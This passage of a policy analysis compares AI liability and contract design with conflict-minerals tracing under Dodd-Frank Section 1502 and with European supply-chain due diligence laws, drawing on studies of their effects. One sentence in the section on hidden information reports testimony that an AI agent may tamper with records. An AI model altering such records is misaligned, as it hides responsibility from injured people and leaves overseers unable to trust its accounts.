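Such deals are harder to reach when a developer has many small customers. If 1,000 deployers share the harm equally, each would gain only 0.06 from the developer's precaution, and none would pay 10 for it alone. The developer could charge them all slightly more for a safer model, but only if the deployers could tell it was safer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that few developers publish evidence of how well their safeguards work.

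A liable developer has a similar problem. It can require thousands of customers by contract to supervise their AI products, but it cannot easily check that they do. Under the component rules in the Character.AI case, such requirements might also be used against the developer.

### Indemnities

An indemnity can defeat the purpose of a liability law. Suppose Congress makes the developer pay for all harm, but the developer's standard terms require the deployer to repay every dollar. Injured people can still sue the developer, but the deployer bears the loss. The developer then has no financial reason to spend 10 on safer training, so the total rises from 50 to 82. A small deployer that can't negotiate may have to accept these terms.

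An indemnity can also improve the result. If the law makes only the deployer liable, the developer could promise to cover half of the deployer's losses. Both companies would then have reason to act, and the total would fall from 82 to 32. A large hospital group may be able to demand such a promise. But the indemnities that AWS and Anthropic offer customers cover only intellectual property claims, not physical injury. Congress could limit the indemnities that small deployers give large developers, although a developer could still recover some of the cost by raising prices.

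### Insolvency

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. Suppose the expected harm of 100 is a 10 percent chance of a loss of 1,000. The deployer's supervision lowers that chance by 3 percentage points, but the deployer has only 200 to lose. Supervision therefore costs the deployer 12 and saves it only 6 (3 percent of 200). If only the deployer is liable, neither company acts and the total cost is 100. When an accident happens, the injured receive at most 200 of the 1,000 they lost.

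Insolvency also limits how much an indemnity can weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions. If the developer is liable and the same poor deployer has promised to repay it, the developer can recover only 200 and must pay the other 800 itself. Its precaution costs 10 and lowers the chance of an accident by 6 percentage points, which saves it 48. The developer therefore takes the precaution, and the total is 50. An indemnity from a rich customer would weaken this incentive much more. A poor customer that gives an indemnity might go bankrupt without making anyone safer.

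Even a large developer might be unable to pay for the damage from an attack that shut down hospitals or banks across the country. Lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, owners of large American reactors must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. In return, the law caps what they owe.

### Hidden information

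The calculation assumes that everyone knows what each precaution costs and achieves. In practice, a deployer may not know how often the model fails, so it cannot tell whether supervision is worth 12. The developer may not know how dangerous the product's use is.

Hidden evidence weakens negligence law in particular. Suppose the deployer takes its precaution, but injured people can prove the developer's carelessness only one time in ten because its test results are secret. A developer that skips its own precaution leaves 70 in harm but expects to pay only 7, less than the 10 it saves. The total cost is then 82, even though the law requires both companies to be careful. The Workday applicants face a similar obstacle because they cannot see the vendor's tests for bias.

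Under strict liability, injured people do not have to prove carelessness, but they must still show which AI system harmed them and who is responsible for it. That requires reliable records, and Painter's testimony suggests that an AI agent may tamper with them.

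## Conflict minerals: what mandatory tracing achieved

Legislators can also tackle hidden information directly by making companies trace their supply chains and publish what they find. The United States did this for four metals in 2010, in Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking. *No Blood in my Mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2026) calls Section 1502 the world's first mandatory rule on supply chain due diligence, which means finding, preventing and reporting harms in a company's own operations and those of its suppliers.

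The four metals are tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Phones contain tantalum in their capacitors and tin in their solder, and toolmakers use tungsten in drill bits. Some of the ore comes from the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups tax miners or control mines. One estimate put these groups' income from the four metals at about $185 million in 2008. Congress hoped that requiring companies to investigate their purchases and report publicly would stop them from financing the armed groups.

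### What companies must do

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, wrote the detailed rule in 2012. Companies filed their first reports in 2014. The rule has three steps:

1. A company that files reports with the SEC checks whether it makes products, or has others make them, that need any of the four metals. If not, it has no further duty.
2. If so, it must inquire in good faith each year whether the metals came from Congo or one of nine neighboring countries, or from scrap. It files the result with the SEC.
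3. If it has reason to believe that the metals may have come from the region and may not be scrap, it must investigate their source and who handled them on the way. It must then publish a report on what it did and found, including which smelters processed the metals.

The third step has lost much of its force. The rule originally made companies say which products they had "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'", but an appeals court held in 2014 that this violated free speech. SEC staff then excused companies from an independent audit of their investigation unless they chose to call a product conflict free. In 2017, the staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the third step. That relief still applied to filings due in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*. Most companies have kept publishing the full report, partly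 because the staff's statement was unclear, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*.

Under Section 1502, a company that uses minerals that financed an armed group only has to report it, Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. The section does not punish the use itself, but the company can face penalties for giving false information or failing to investigate in good faith. Since 2014, separate sanctions have covered support for armed groups through illegal trade. Otherwise, the law relies on customers, investors and campaigners to react to what companies publish.

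### Why auditors go to the smelter

A phone maker is many steps removed from the mines that supply its minerals. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which evaluates federal programs for Congress, notes that a company may have about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. Some electronic parts pass back and forth between factories several times. About 95 percent of companies that file reports send their suppliers a questionnaire, but the answers are often poor. Some distributors refuse to reply because they don't manufacture anything. Other suppliers describe everything they sell, not just what the customer bought.

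The world's supply of the four metals passes through a limited number of smelters and refiners, which turn ore into metal. By contrast, a Congolese official estimated that Congo alone has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these metals. Smelters and refiners are also the last place where anyone can examine the ore. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* that melting destroys the mineral and chemical traits that could reveal its origin. One audit of a smelter can therefore spare many companies from tracing the same ore separately.

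The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, runs the largest audit program. Independent assessors check how a smelter manages and buys its ore, and the program publishes a list of smelters that pass. A phone maker can compare this list with the smelters its suppliers name. GAO estimates that 79 percent of companies that filed in 2023 used data from such programs.

Certification appears to affect which smelters companies buy from. Baik and colleagues found that more SEC-registered companies bought from a smelter, directly or through suppliers, once it had passed an audit. Companies whose reports attracted more downloads were also more likely to move toward certified smelters, which suggests that public attention matters. But fewer than half of companies name their smelters, so this evidence comes from the more open ones.

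A smelter audit depends on the accuracy of the records that arrive with the ore. In the main tracing programs, workers put ore from approved mines into tagged bags, and the tags serve as evidence of origin. In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used program had allowed tags on ore from unapproved mines, including some that armed groups occupied. GAO recommended in 2016 that the US Commerce Department assess the accuracy of private audits, but the department had not acted on the recommendation by February 2023.

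Smelters also treat the countries they buy from as a commercial secret, so some audit programs publish one combined list of countries for all their smelters. A phone maker can know that its smelter passed its audit without knowing where the metal in its phones came from. Some smelters have left the programs, arguing that many of their direct customers do not have to comply with the American rule.

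### How many companies learned the origin

The law could succeed by getting companies to complete the paperwork, by getting them to find out where their minerals came from, or by reducing harm to people in Congo. GAO measured the first two using a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023. The table restates GAO's estimates as numbers per 100 companies that filed. The estimates have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points.

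| Result in 2023 | Companies per 100 that filed |
|---|---:|
| Asked where their minerals came from | 97 |
| Investigated further | 94 |
| Investigated but could not determine the origin | 58 |
| Investigated and could tell whether the minerals had financed armed groups | 14 |

The third row comes from GAO's estimate that 62 percent of the companies that investigated could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. The companies in the last row all said that their minerals had not financed armed groups, and no company in GAO's sample reported financing one. Yet researchers from the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian institute, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023 and found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35 percent of the small tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and 55 percent of the small gold mines. Some of this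 ore may well end up in American products.

Companies have not clearly become better at tracing their minerals, despite years of practice. Among those that investigated, 67 percent could not confirm the source in 2015, according to GAO (2016). GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings shows that the share was 44 percent in its sample for 2020 and 53 percent in its sample for 2022. It reached 62 percent in 2023. The samples were small, so some of this change may be chance. Companies have made a little more progress in determining whether their minerals financed armed groups. About 97 percent could not tell in 2015, compared with about 85 percent in 2023.

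Defenders of the rule can point to the smelters and refiners it revealed in the middle of the supply chain. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, in *Supply Chain Due Diligence*, report that company filings identified more than a thousand, compared with about 180 known before. The new total may include duplicates, since Baik and colleagues were left with 301 distinct smelters after matching names in filings to an industry database. Even so, companies and campaigners now know much more about whom to question. Public comments also favored the law when its repeal was being considered in 2017. Baik and colleagues read all 323 comments sent to the SEC and counted 270 in support.

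### What happened to the mineral trade

The rule affected trade far more than the filings suggest. Moreau-Kastler studied exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from Congo and its neighbors between 2006 and 2017, leaving out gold because its trade records were unreliable. The study compared growth in these exports with growth in the region's exports of other minerals, such as copper and cobalt. It then made the same comparison for the rest of the world and took the difference, which removes changes that affected the whole region or the world market for a particular metal.

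The estimated effect, β, translates into a proportional change in exports:

change = e^β − 1

Exports to most destinations were an estimated 76.5 percent lower than they would otherwise have been (β = −1.451). This widely quoted figure leaves out exports to "legal havens", places whose laws make it easy to hide who is trading what. For all destinations together, the estimated fall was about 58 percent (β = −0.871), but the effect varied so much between buyers that this result could be due to chance. Still, the raw figures show that the region's export volume in 2011 was 60 percent of its 2009 level and did not recover until 2017.

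Exports fell even though few companies could trace their minerals, because companies could avoid the region without knowing where their ore came from. Some told their suppliers to buy only from other parts of the world, which also spared them the investigation. Exports from other producing countries rose by 22 percent. A Rwandan mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market rather than a "conflict-free" one. The fall in exports is a poor measure of success because buyers who avoid the whole region also stop buying from peaceful mines.

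Part of the trade appears to have shifted to legal havens, whose average share of the region's exports rose from 41 percent before 2010 to 56 percent afterwards. Moreau-Kastler attributes 18 percent of the overall fall in exports to avoidance through these places. The figure was about 24 percent in an earlier version of the study, so the estimate depends on the model used. Switzerland, Luxembourg, Liechtenstein and Malaysia account for most of the diversion, rather than trading hubs such as Hong Kong and Dubai.

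The four countries have metal-processing industries, and a smelter there can blend ores from several places so that nobody can identify the source. Legal havens also sent relatively more of the metals to countries where American companies have suppliers. This pattern suggests avoidance, but trade statistics do not track individual shipments. Moreau-Kastler acknowledges that Congolese exporters may instead have turned to buyers who cared less about bad publicity.

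Miners and traders in the region earned less. Moreau-Kastler estimates that local prices of the three metals fell by about 16 percent, and would have fallen by another 2.5 percentage points without the legal havens. These havens protected some miners' incomes, but they may have protected armed groups' incomes too. Nagamori and Nishimura (2025), in *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports*, conclude that the rule destroyed the normal price mechanism for Congolese tin, so that demand responded much less to price.

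### Violence and livelihoods

GAO found no evidence that the rule reduced violence in eastern Congo. It compared the territories the rule was most likely to affect with others nearby, using monthly records of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians from July 2004 to December 2022. The analysis allowed for mineral prices, rainfall, past violence and lasting differences between territories. In affected territories with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in any month rose by 43 to 95 percent of its earlier average. A separate analysis found no change in neighboring countries.

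Armed groups had reason to move to gold, which is valuable, easy to carry and easy to melt down. Much of Congo's gold also goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia that the American rule does not cover. Tin ore, by contrast, is bulky and contains surrounding rock that can help identify its origin.

Several peer-reviewed studies reached similar conclusions. Parker and Vadheim (2017) found more looting and violence against civilians in the first years after the law passed, perhaps because armed groups were replacing lost income. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) found more battles, looting and attacks on civilians in territories with an average number of gold mines. Bloem (2023) estimated that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016. Bloem also found 42 to 51 percent fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten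 mines that researchers visited, and the job losses may have made joining an armed group more attractive.

Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, just after the American law passed. GAO, like earlier researchers, counted the territories under the ban among those most affected by the law, so their analyses can't fully separate the effects of the ban from those of the law. A six-month ban is unlikely to explain changes that lasted more than a decade, but it could have started them. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results.

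The best evidence for the defenders comes from Baik and colleagues, who studied conflict after companies began to file. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometers across, and compared mining squares with other squares, both in countries the rule covers and in countries it doesn't. After 2014, conflict in the covered countries' mining areas fell by about 35 percent relative to the other areas. Rising mineral prices also led to less additional conflict than before. Within eastern Congo, conflict fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, but there were weak signs that it rose around gold mines.

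These results can be partly reconciled with GAO's. Baik and colleagues' data begin in 2010, so their "before" period is one in which, according to other researchers, the law made violence worse. Part of the later fall may have been a return to earlier levels. Their map of Africa also includes large industrial mines, whereas GAO studied small ones, which armed groups disrupt more often. Together, the studies suggest that the law did damage when it passed and that tracing later helped around some mines. They do not show that eastern Congo as a whole became safer.

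Other evidence suggests that tracing reduced armed groups' income from the three metals. The State Department reported in 2017 that tracing programs had led to reforms that reduced armed groups' presence around these mines, and UN investigators agreed that the groups had fewer opportunities to profit from them. A 2020 study found that households near mines with tracing programs reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, though they did not report feeling safer. These gains can disappear quickly. In December 2023, UN investigators reported that due diligence for the three metals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province, where armed groups interfered widely with mining.

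Armed groups also make money from roadblocks, timber, kidnapping and taxes on farmers. One group, M23, earned an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods across a single border crossing. Experts told GAO they would not expect a disclosure rule alone to meaningfully reduce violence, because minerals help pay for the fighting but are not its main cause. *Price Responses of Rwandan Tungsten Exports under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2026) cites Hanai (2021), who similarly argued that the rules changed how companies and armed groups behaved but left the links between minerals and conflict in place.

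### The cost and the campaign for repeal

American manufacturers say they are paying for a law that does not work. In 2011, their trade group, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), predicted initial costs of $9.4 billion to $16 billion. A letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cites a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours. That is about $537,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. The cost was substantial, but far below NAM's forecast. One large NAM member reported in 2017 that it was spending $2 million a year.

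Moreau-Kastler gives a much lower figure of about $30,000 a year for an average company that files a full report, based on a 2.8 percent rise in administrative costs. That figure is hard to believe because it assumes that the average company's administrative costs were about $1.1 million a year, although the regulated companies' annual sales averaged more than $5 billion. If administrative costs were closer to $1 billion, the same percentage would mean about $30 million a year, far more than the NAM member reported. The study is therefore more reliable on trade than on the cost of compliance.

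The campaign to end the rule gained ground in 2026. In January, a House committee approved a repeal bill by 30 to 24, according to APA Engineering's *U.S. Introduces Bill to Repeal Conflict Minerals Disclosure Rules*. In June, the chairman and vice chairman of the Financial Services Committee asked President Trump to end, narrow or waive the requirements. They argued that the rule drives American companies out of Central Africa and leaves its minerals to China. The fall in exports gives this argument some support, but it does not show that Chinese companies gained because of the rule.

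The president can end the requirements once armed groups no longer take part in the mineral trade and benefit from it. UN investigators reported in June 2024 that armed groups, including M23, still controlled the trade in part of North Kivu. To waive the requirements, the president only has to find that doing so serves national security. Even repeal would not end all the paperwork, because many customers require information about minerals in their contracts. GAO's 2024 report was the last that Congress required from it, so there may be no further official evaluation.

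### Could model developers be AI's smelters?

Large model developers resemble smelters in that a few of them supply thousands of products. An auditor could examine a developer once, and every company that builds on its models could use the results. The audit could confirm what data went into a model, which version the developer tested and whether it ran the tests it describes. Integrators could then insist on audited models, as some phone makers insist on audited smelters. To help them, the auditor would have to publish more than a pass mark. Otherwise a software firm would know only that the developer passed, like a phone maker that knows its smelter passed but not where the metal came from.

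The comparison fails when the auditor has to check behavior, because companies later in the chain can change it. Tin's origin stays the same whatever a factory does with it, so a smelter audit remains relevant for the finished phone. A model may decline questions about medicines during an audit and answer them after an integrator has fine-tuned it or told it to be friendly. The harm also occurs at a different point in the chain. Violence at a mine happens before the ore reaches the smelter, so the auditor could learn of it from good records. The clinic's patient asks about ibuprofen long after the developer's audit has ended. The software firm could use that audit to learn what it is starting with, but someone would still have to test the finished assistant.

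## European due diligence laws: how companies responded

Section 1502 mainly made companies report on four metals. France, Norway and Germany have gone further. Their laws require companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains, whatever they buy, and to act on what they find. All three laws build on the United Nations' 2011 guiding principles for business. Under these principles, a company should assess the harm it causes or could cause, act on it, check whether the action worked, and report publicly.

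### Who must look, and how far

The table shows the main differences between the laws.

| | France (2017) | Norway (2022) | Germany (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than 5,000 employees in France or more than 10,000 worldwide | Any two of: 50 full-time employees, revenue of 70 million kroner (about €6 million), assets of 35 million kroner | At least 1,000 employees in Germany (3,000 in the first year) |
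| Reach down the chain | Subsidiaries, and suppliers and subcontractors with an established business relationship | All suppliers, back to the raw materials | Own operations and direct suppliers every year, others only after "substantiated knowledge" of abuse |
| Who enforces it | Courts | Consumer Authority | BAFA, the federal export control office |
| Can victims sue under it? | Yes, if compliance would have prevented the harm | No | No |

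The German law requires a company to investigate its indirect suppliers only once it has solid information about abuse there, which gives it an incentive to stay uninformed. The Norwegian law has no such limit, but it applies to firms with little power over a distant mine or plantation.

German victims can still sue under other laws, such as the general law on negligence. In Norway, anyone, including a worker or journalist, can ask a company in writing how it deals with actual and possible harm. The company has to answer, but this right doesn't entitle the person to compensation.

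### What enforcement has produced

The leading French case concerns La Poste, the state-owned postal company. A union sued it over its vigilance plan, which French law requires to rank the company's risks and set out its precautions. The union was worried about undocumented migrants working for subcontractors of La Poste's parcel business. In December 2023, the Paris Judicial Court found the plan's list of risks too general to show which needed attention first. It ordered La Poste to rank its risks, base its checks on subcontractors on that ranking, consult unions about a complaints channel and publish a real system for monitoring results.

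The court refused to order specific protections for the subcontractors' workers, and it set no daily fine for delay. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in June 2025. French judges can therefore make a company write a better plan, but in this case they let La Poste choose the precautions.

Other cases have taken years. In 2023, a court dismissed the first lawsuit over TotalEnergies' oil projects in Uganda and Tanzania on procedural grounds, more than three years after campaigners filed it. *Beyond Compliance*, a December 2025 comparison of the three laws by the anti-slavery organization Walk Free, concludes that such lawsuits have largely failed to make companies comply. They have, however, made some company records accessible. According to the OECD's *Reporting requirement in social and environmental due diligence legislation* (2026), Paris judges have ruled that a company may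 keep a detailed list of its suppliers confidential, but not its reports on working conditions at suppliers or the minutes of internal meetings. The Workday applicants, by contrast, could not get the vendor's bias tests.

Norway's Consumer Authority issued its first penalties in 2024, against a company that had not answered a request for information. Walk Free points out that Norway has so far enforced procedural duties, such as answering requests and publishing statements, and has not yet tested whether companies protect people.

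BAFA has much stronger powers on paper. It can fine a large company up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, but the government has repeatedly told companies that it will not punish missing or late reports. Pitz's expert statement to the German parliament quotes the government's human rights report on this policy. In August 2026, ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that BAFA's supply chain department had filled 83 of its 101 planned posts, and that only 38 people worked on supply chain checks. Two people ran the department's eight units. In an internal letter, the economics ministry had welcomed the use of the department's staff for other work.

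The agency has still had some effect. In 2023 it intervened publicly when unpaid truck drivers went on strike at Gräfenhausen, a German motorway stop, and the drivers eventually received their wages. It also intervened after reports of high arsenic levels near a Moroccan cobalt mine that supplies a German carmaker, and the mine's operators apparently took measures immediately.

### How the EU directive shrank

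In 2024, the EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which would have given every member state a law of this kind. Legislators cut it back before any company had to comply.

| | As adopted in 2024 | As amended in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
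| Upper limit on fines | At least 5 percent of worldwide turnover | 3 percent |
| Compensation for victims | An EU-wide rule | Left to national law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Dropped |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |

The new thresholds removed about 70 percent of the companies from the law's scope. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinationals, counts 2,907 that are still covered, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are headquartered outside the EU. The law covers a non-EU company if its turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion.

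The main duty to find and address harm remains, but it is narrower. A company first uses reasonably available information to identify the areas where serious harm is most likely, then studies those areas in depth. If several areas look equally bad, the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* allows the company to start with its direct business partners. This order makes sense for a company with thousands of suppliers, but it can draw attention away from the far end of the chain, where the company knows least.

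Member states have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law. They may still let victims sue, and the European Commission notes that victims have a right to full compensation wherever national law makes the company liable. *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (Rühl, 2026) urges governments to create such liability even though the EU no longer requires it.

Much now depends on national politics. In Germany, the governing coalition agreed in July 2026 to adopt the directive's narrower scope, which would leave the German law covering about 150 companies, according to van Rinsum (2026), in *Reformpaket der Koalition*. The directive contains a clause meant to stop governments from weakening existing laws, so a cut of this size could face a legal challenge. Parliament had not voted on a replacement by late August, and the existing law remained in force. The justice ministry was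 still deciding on companies' liability in November, according to Otten (2026), in *JETZT*, a message to supporters of the environmental group Robin Wood.

The directive may be narrowed again. The US government has pressed the EU to exempt American companies, Abdulla reported in August (*US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms*, 2026). In a November letter, American business groups called the directive a threat to the US economy and sovereignty (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD*, 2026).

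### What companies wrote down

Most of the systematic evidence on the three national laws comes from companies' own statements. Walk Free and the research platform Wikirate scored 99 of these statements (31 from Germany, 31 from France and 37 from Norway). They also scored 126 statements under the British and Australian modern slavery acts, which require companies to report but not to carry out due diligence. For each of the three due diligence laws, the table shows the share of statements that contained each item.

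| Statement includes | Germany | France | Norway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one incident of worker exploitation | 58% | 26% | 24% |
| A complaints channel open to suppliers' workers | 97% | 81% | 59% |
| Identified risks | 61% | 58% | 78% |

Companies in each country scored best where their law is most specific. German companies have to disclose incidents, and more than twice as many did so as elsewhere. Norway gives more detailed instructions on identifying risks, and its companies did best at that. Across the three laws, 78 percent of statements described a complaints channel for suppliers' workers, compared with 41 percent under the modern slavery acts. Walk Free concludes that due diligence laws are the better model, though it cautions that the legal frameworks and reporting periods differed.

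The statements include much less information about what happened to the people affected. Seventy-four percent mentioned a process for remedying harm, but only 11 percent of those described remedies centered on workers, such as compensation. Many companies grouped complaints under broad labels like "social standards" without saying where the problem was or whether anyone had solved it.

*Mandatory human rights due diligence and corporate disclosure*, an academic comparison of reports by 30 leading companies in each country, uses a stricter standard for disclosure. It found that only one French report and two Norwegian ones disclosed actual harm to people. The French company, L'Oréal, published how often its supplier audits had found particular problems, including breaches of its rules on working hours and forced labor. Norway's Equinor reported finding signs of forced labor affecting 61 people.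 Walk Free's higher figures probably include vaguer mentions of incidents, and the two samples contain different companies.

The other French companies wrote mostly about procedures and general risks. One vigilance plan ran to 38,640 words. A typical plan names child labor as a priority and lists staff training as the response, but gives no figures on child labor before or after the training. Readers can't tell whether the training reduced child labor, and the company may not know either.

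According to the same comparison, only the German rules are detailed enough to make companies more accountable, because BAFA's online form has a long series of set questions, with follow-ups to some answers. However, the German evidence is also the most likely to be biased in companies' favor. BAFA had kept postponing the deadline, so the researchers could study only companies that had chosen to publish early, and those companies may have better records than the rest.

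Both studies measure what companies put in their documents, which may not reflect how they treat their workers. A company that discloses an incident may treat its workers better than one that reports none, or it may look harder for problems, so a rise in reported incidents could be a good sign.

### What companies did

Dupont, Pietrzak and Verbrugge (2024), in *A step in the right direction, or more of the same*, reviewed the available empirical studies of due diligence laws to find out how the laws had changed companies' practices and how those practices had affected others in the supply chain. Most companies had concentrated on formal compliance and tried to pass responsibilities and costs on to their suppliers. Reporting had improved, but companies still relied mostly on codes of conduct and audits, as they had when due diligence was voluntary. Dupont and colleagues warn that this may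 worsen the position of suppliers and workers who were already weak.

*Effects of global supply chain due diligence regulations*, a review by Makris, Bülow and colleagues, describes the evidence as fragmented and drawn mainly from individual case studies, and says it is too early for firm conclusions. Case studies can show that companies pass costs to suppliers and how they do it, but not how much money is involved or what share of companies do so.

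The most detailed account of changed conduct is *The Impact of Due Diligence Legislation* (Schufft, 2026), from the campaign groups Germanwatch and Misereor. Germanwatch interviewed 21 people from unions, companies, associations and campaign groups about the German law. In one case, a haulage firm refused to pay a truck driver who had gone four months without wages, even after a union advice network stepped in. The driver then complained to the firm's large customers, which the law covered, and received the money immediately.

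In Turkey, a German retailer sued to overturn official recognition of a union at its own operations. It agreed to negotiate after the union and its international partners threatened action under the German law, and the resulting agreement raised pay for nearly 1,000 employees. In Ecuador and Costa Rica, unions complained about four German supermarket chains that bought bananas from plantations with poor conditions. One supplier paid wages it owed, and another stopped using employment agencies. Two of the four chains still refused to work out effective measures with the people affected, so the Ecuadorian union, some of the workers and campaign groups took the matter to BAFA.

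These examples are valuable because they show better treatment rather than better paperwork. However, supporters of the law selected them as successes, and other pressures contributed in each case. Schufft says they are not a comprehensive assessment. They do suggest how the law can work. A driver or a union knew about the harm, a large customer had the power to stop it, and the law gave the customer a reason to listen. A company that only sends questionnaires may never hear from the driver.

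No study has yet measured harm across many companies under the German law. Schufft says this is because change takes time and because nobody can observe an accident that due diligence prevented. The second reason is only partly convincing, since researchers can compare accident rates or unpaid wages among suppliers to companies just above and just below the law's size threshold. The comparison would be imperfect because many suppliers serve both groups, but researchers would learn more about workers from it than from another count of policies.

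### Profits, imports and the case for repeal

Researchers have already made a comparison of this kind for profits. Bernhard Reinsberg and Christoph Steinert used data on more than 11,000 French firms, as the University of Zurich's *Economic Success and Ethical Supply Chains Not Mutually Exclusive* reports. They compared firms just above the French law's thresholds with firms just below them over time. As in Moreau-Kastler's study of mineral exports, the basic idea is to subtract one group's change from the other's:

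effect = (covered firms after − before) − (other firms after − before)

If covered firms' profit margins rose from 6 to 7 percent while other firms' rose from 5 to 6, the estimated effect would be zero, because both groups gained one percentage point.

Reinsberg and Steinert found some higher costs before the law took effect but no evidence of lasting damage to profit or revenue. They also found that the law didn't discourage companies from joining the UN Global Compact, a voluntary set of principles on human rights, labor and the environment. Joining it is a promise, so the study provides little evidence of how companies treated workers. Few French firms have close to 5,000 employees, so the key comparison uses far fewer than 11,000 firms and could miss a modest effect.

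The result could also mean either that due diligence costs a large company little or that the company passed much of the cost to suppliers, as Dupont and colleagues found. Suppliers' accounts would help distinguish between the two.

Opponents of the laws also point to harm outside the large companies. The German Economic Institute, an employer-funded research body, reports that German imports from the least developed economies fell by almost 18 percent after the German law took effect, and presents the fall as a warning about the EU directive (IW, 2025). If buyers left poor countries to avoid the paperwork, workers there would lose jobs, much as miners did when buyers avoided Central Africa. But the law may not have caused the fall, because Germany's economy was weak in those years. A fair test would compare Germany's imports with those of similar countries that had no such law. *Vereinfachtes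 Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* (2025), from the institute's news service iwd, argues that even the reduced directive could make European companies less competitive and reduce their imports from developing countries.

Reporting appears fairly cheap. According to the OECD, the German government expects abolishing the annual reports to save companies about €4.1 million a year, or around €5,000 per report. That figure excludes the cost of investigating suppliers and fixing problems. Abolishing the reports would save little money, and it would remove the only part of the German system with clear evidence of an effect on disclosure.

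Companies are less hostile to the laws than their associations are. The German development ministry published survey results in which only 8 percent of respondents saw a need to reduce the due diligence duties (BMZ's *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG)* (2025)). However, the ministry favors responsible supply chains, and the figure measures opinion rather than the cost of compliance.

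Supporters of the laws blame weak enforcement for weak results, with good reason. BAFA has fewer than half the staff it planned for supply chain checks, and the first French cases took years. The long argument over whether to weaken the laws has also done damage. People involved in applying the German law told Germanwatch that companies had already cut jobs and halted measures because they expected the law to change.

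Weak enforcement is only part of the explanation. German companies disclosed the most incidents even though their government had promised not to punish late reports, which suggests that clear questions help on their own. Stronger enforcement would help workers only if it targeted the right failures. Norway's first penalties were for an unanswered request, and the La Poste judgment was about a plan. If a regulator fined companies for not doing audits, they would do more audits, but those audits might not find anything.

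The case for repeal has a similar gap. Evidence that companies have produced paperwork is a reason to change the law's requirements, but it supports repeal only if no workable version would do better. Germany's planned cut in coverage could provide some of the missing evidence. Companies with 1,000 to 5,000 employees would lose their duties while the largest kept them, and researchers could compare what happens to the suppliers of each group.

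### How a contract passes the duty on

The laws place the duty on large companies because they have the money to investigate and the buying power to demand change. But a large company can use a contract to pass the burden to a small supplier. Suppose a furniture retailer with 8,000 employees buys from a sawmill with 30. The retailer's standard terms require the sawmill to guarantee that nobody used forced labor anywhere in its timber supply, to pay for audits, and to impose the same terms on its own suppliers. The sawmill buys logs from dealers and does not know who felled the trees, but it signs because it needs the order.

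The duty now formally covers logging, but it has moved from the retailer, which could send investigators, to a supplier that can't. If a journalist later finds forced labor, the retailer can show the regulator the supplier's guarantee and cancel the contract. The loggers are no better off, and may have lost a customer.

The burden grows with the number of customers. If the sawmill has 12 large customers and each sends a yearly questionnaire that takes 10 hours, it spends 120 hours a year answering much the same questions. With one shared questionnaire, it would spend 10. The OECD reports that small suppliers often complain of repeated requests, and that most due diligence laws do not specify what information companies should collect from suppliers or in what format.

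European legislators have tried to limit this. BAFA has told companies that they may not simply hand their legal duties to suppliers. When larger partners request information for their sustainability reports, the amended EU rules let a business with fewer than 1,000 employees refuse to give more than a voluntary standard contains. The due diligence directive also calls for fair contract terms with small suppliers and makes the large company pay for the independent checks it demands of them. The Commission is preparing model contract clauses, which companies will not have to use.

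In AI, the duty would often move in the opposite direction, from supplier to buyer. The sawmill is a small supplier selling to a large buyer, whereas the clinic's software firm is a small buyer purchasing from a large cloud platform and a large model developer. The cloud contracts described earlier already require the customer to judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose. If a law made model developers responsible for harm in use, their standard terms could require every integrator to guarantee that its application was safe, test it at its own expense and report the results. The integrator would then be in the sawmill's position, because its guarantee would depend on training data and test results it had never seen.

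AI also has large buyers. A hospital group that wants the booking assistant could demand that the software firm guarantee the assistant will never give dosage advice and cover any losses if it does. The firm could not get the same guarantee from the developer, which sells on standard terms, and could not refuse the hospital group without losing its largest customer. If the product is high-risk, the written agreements that Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires would give the firm a legal argument for help from its suppliers, but no extra bargaining power.

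Whether the duty moves up or down the chain therefore depends on which company can more easily do without the other. Protections modeled on the EU directive would miss much of the problem, because they limit what large buyers can demand of small suppliers. An AI law would also have to limit what large suppliers can demand of small customers. For example, it could void a contract term that makes an integrator guarantee a safety property, unless the developer has supplied the relevant test results and enough access to check them.

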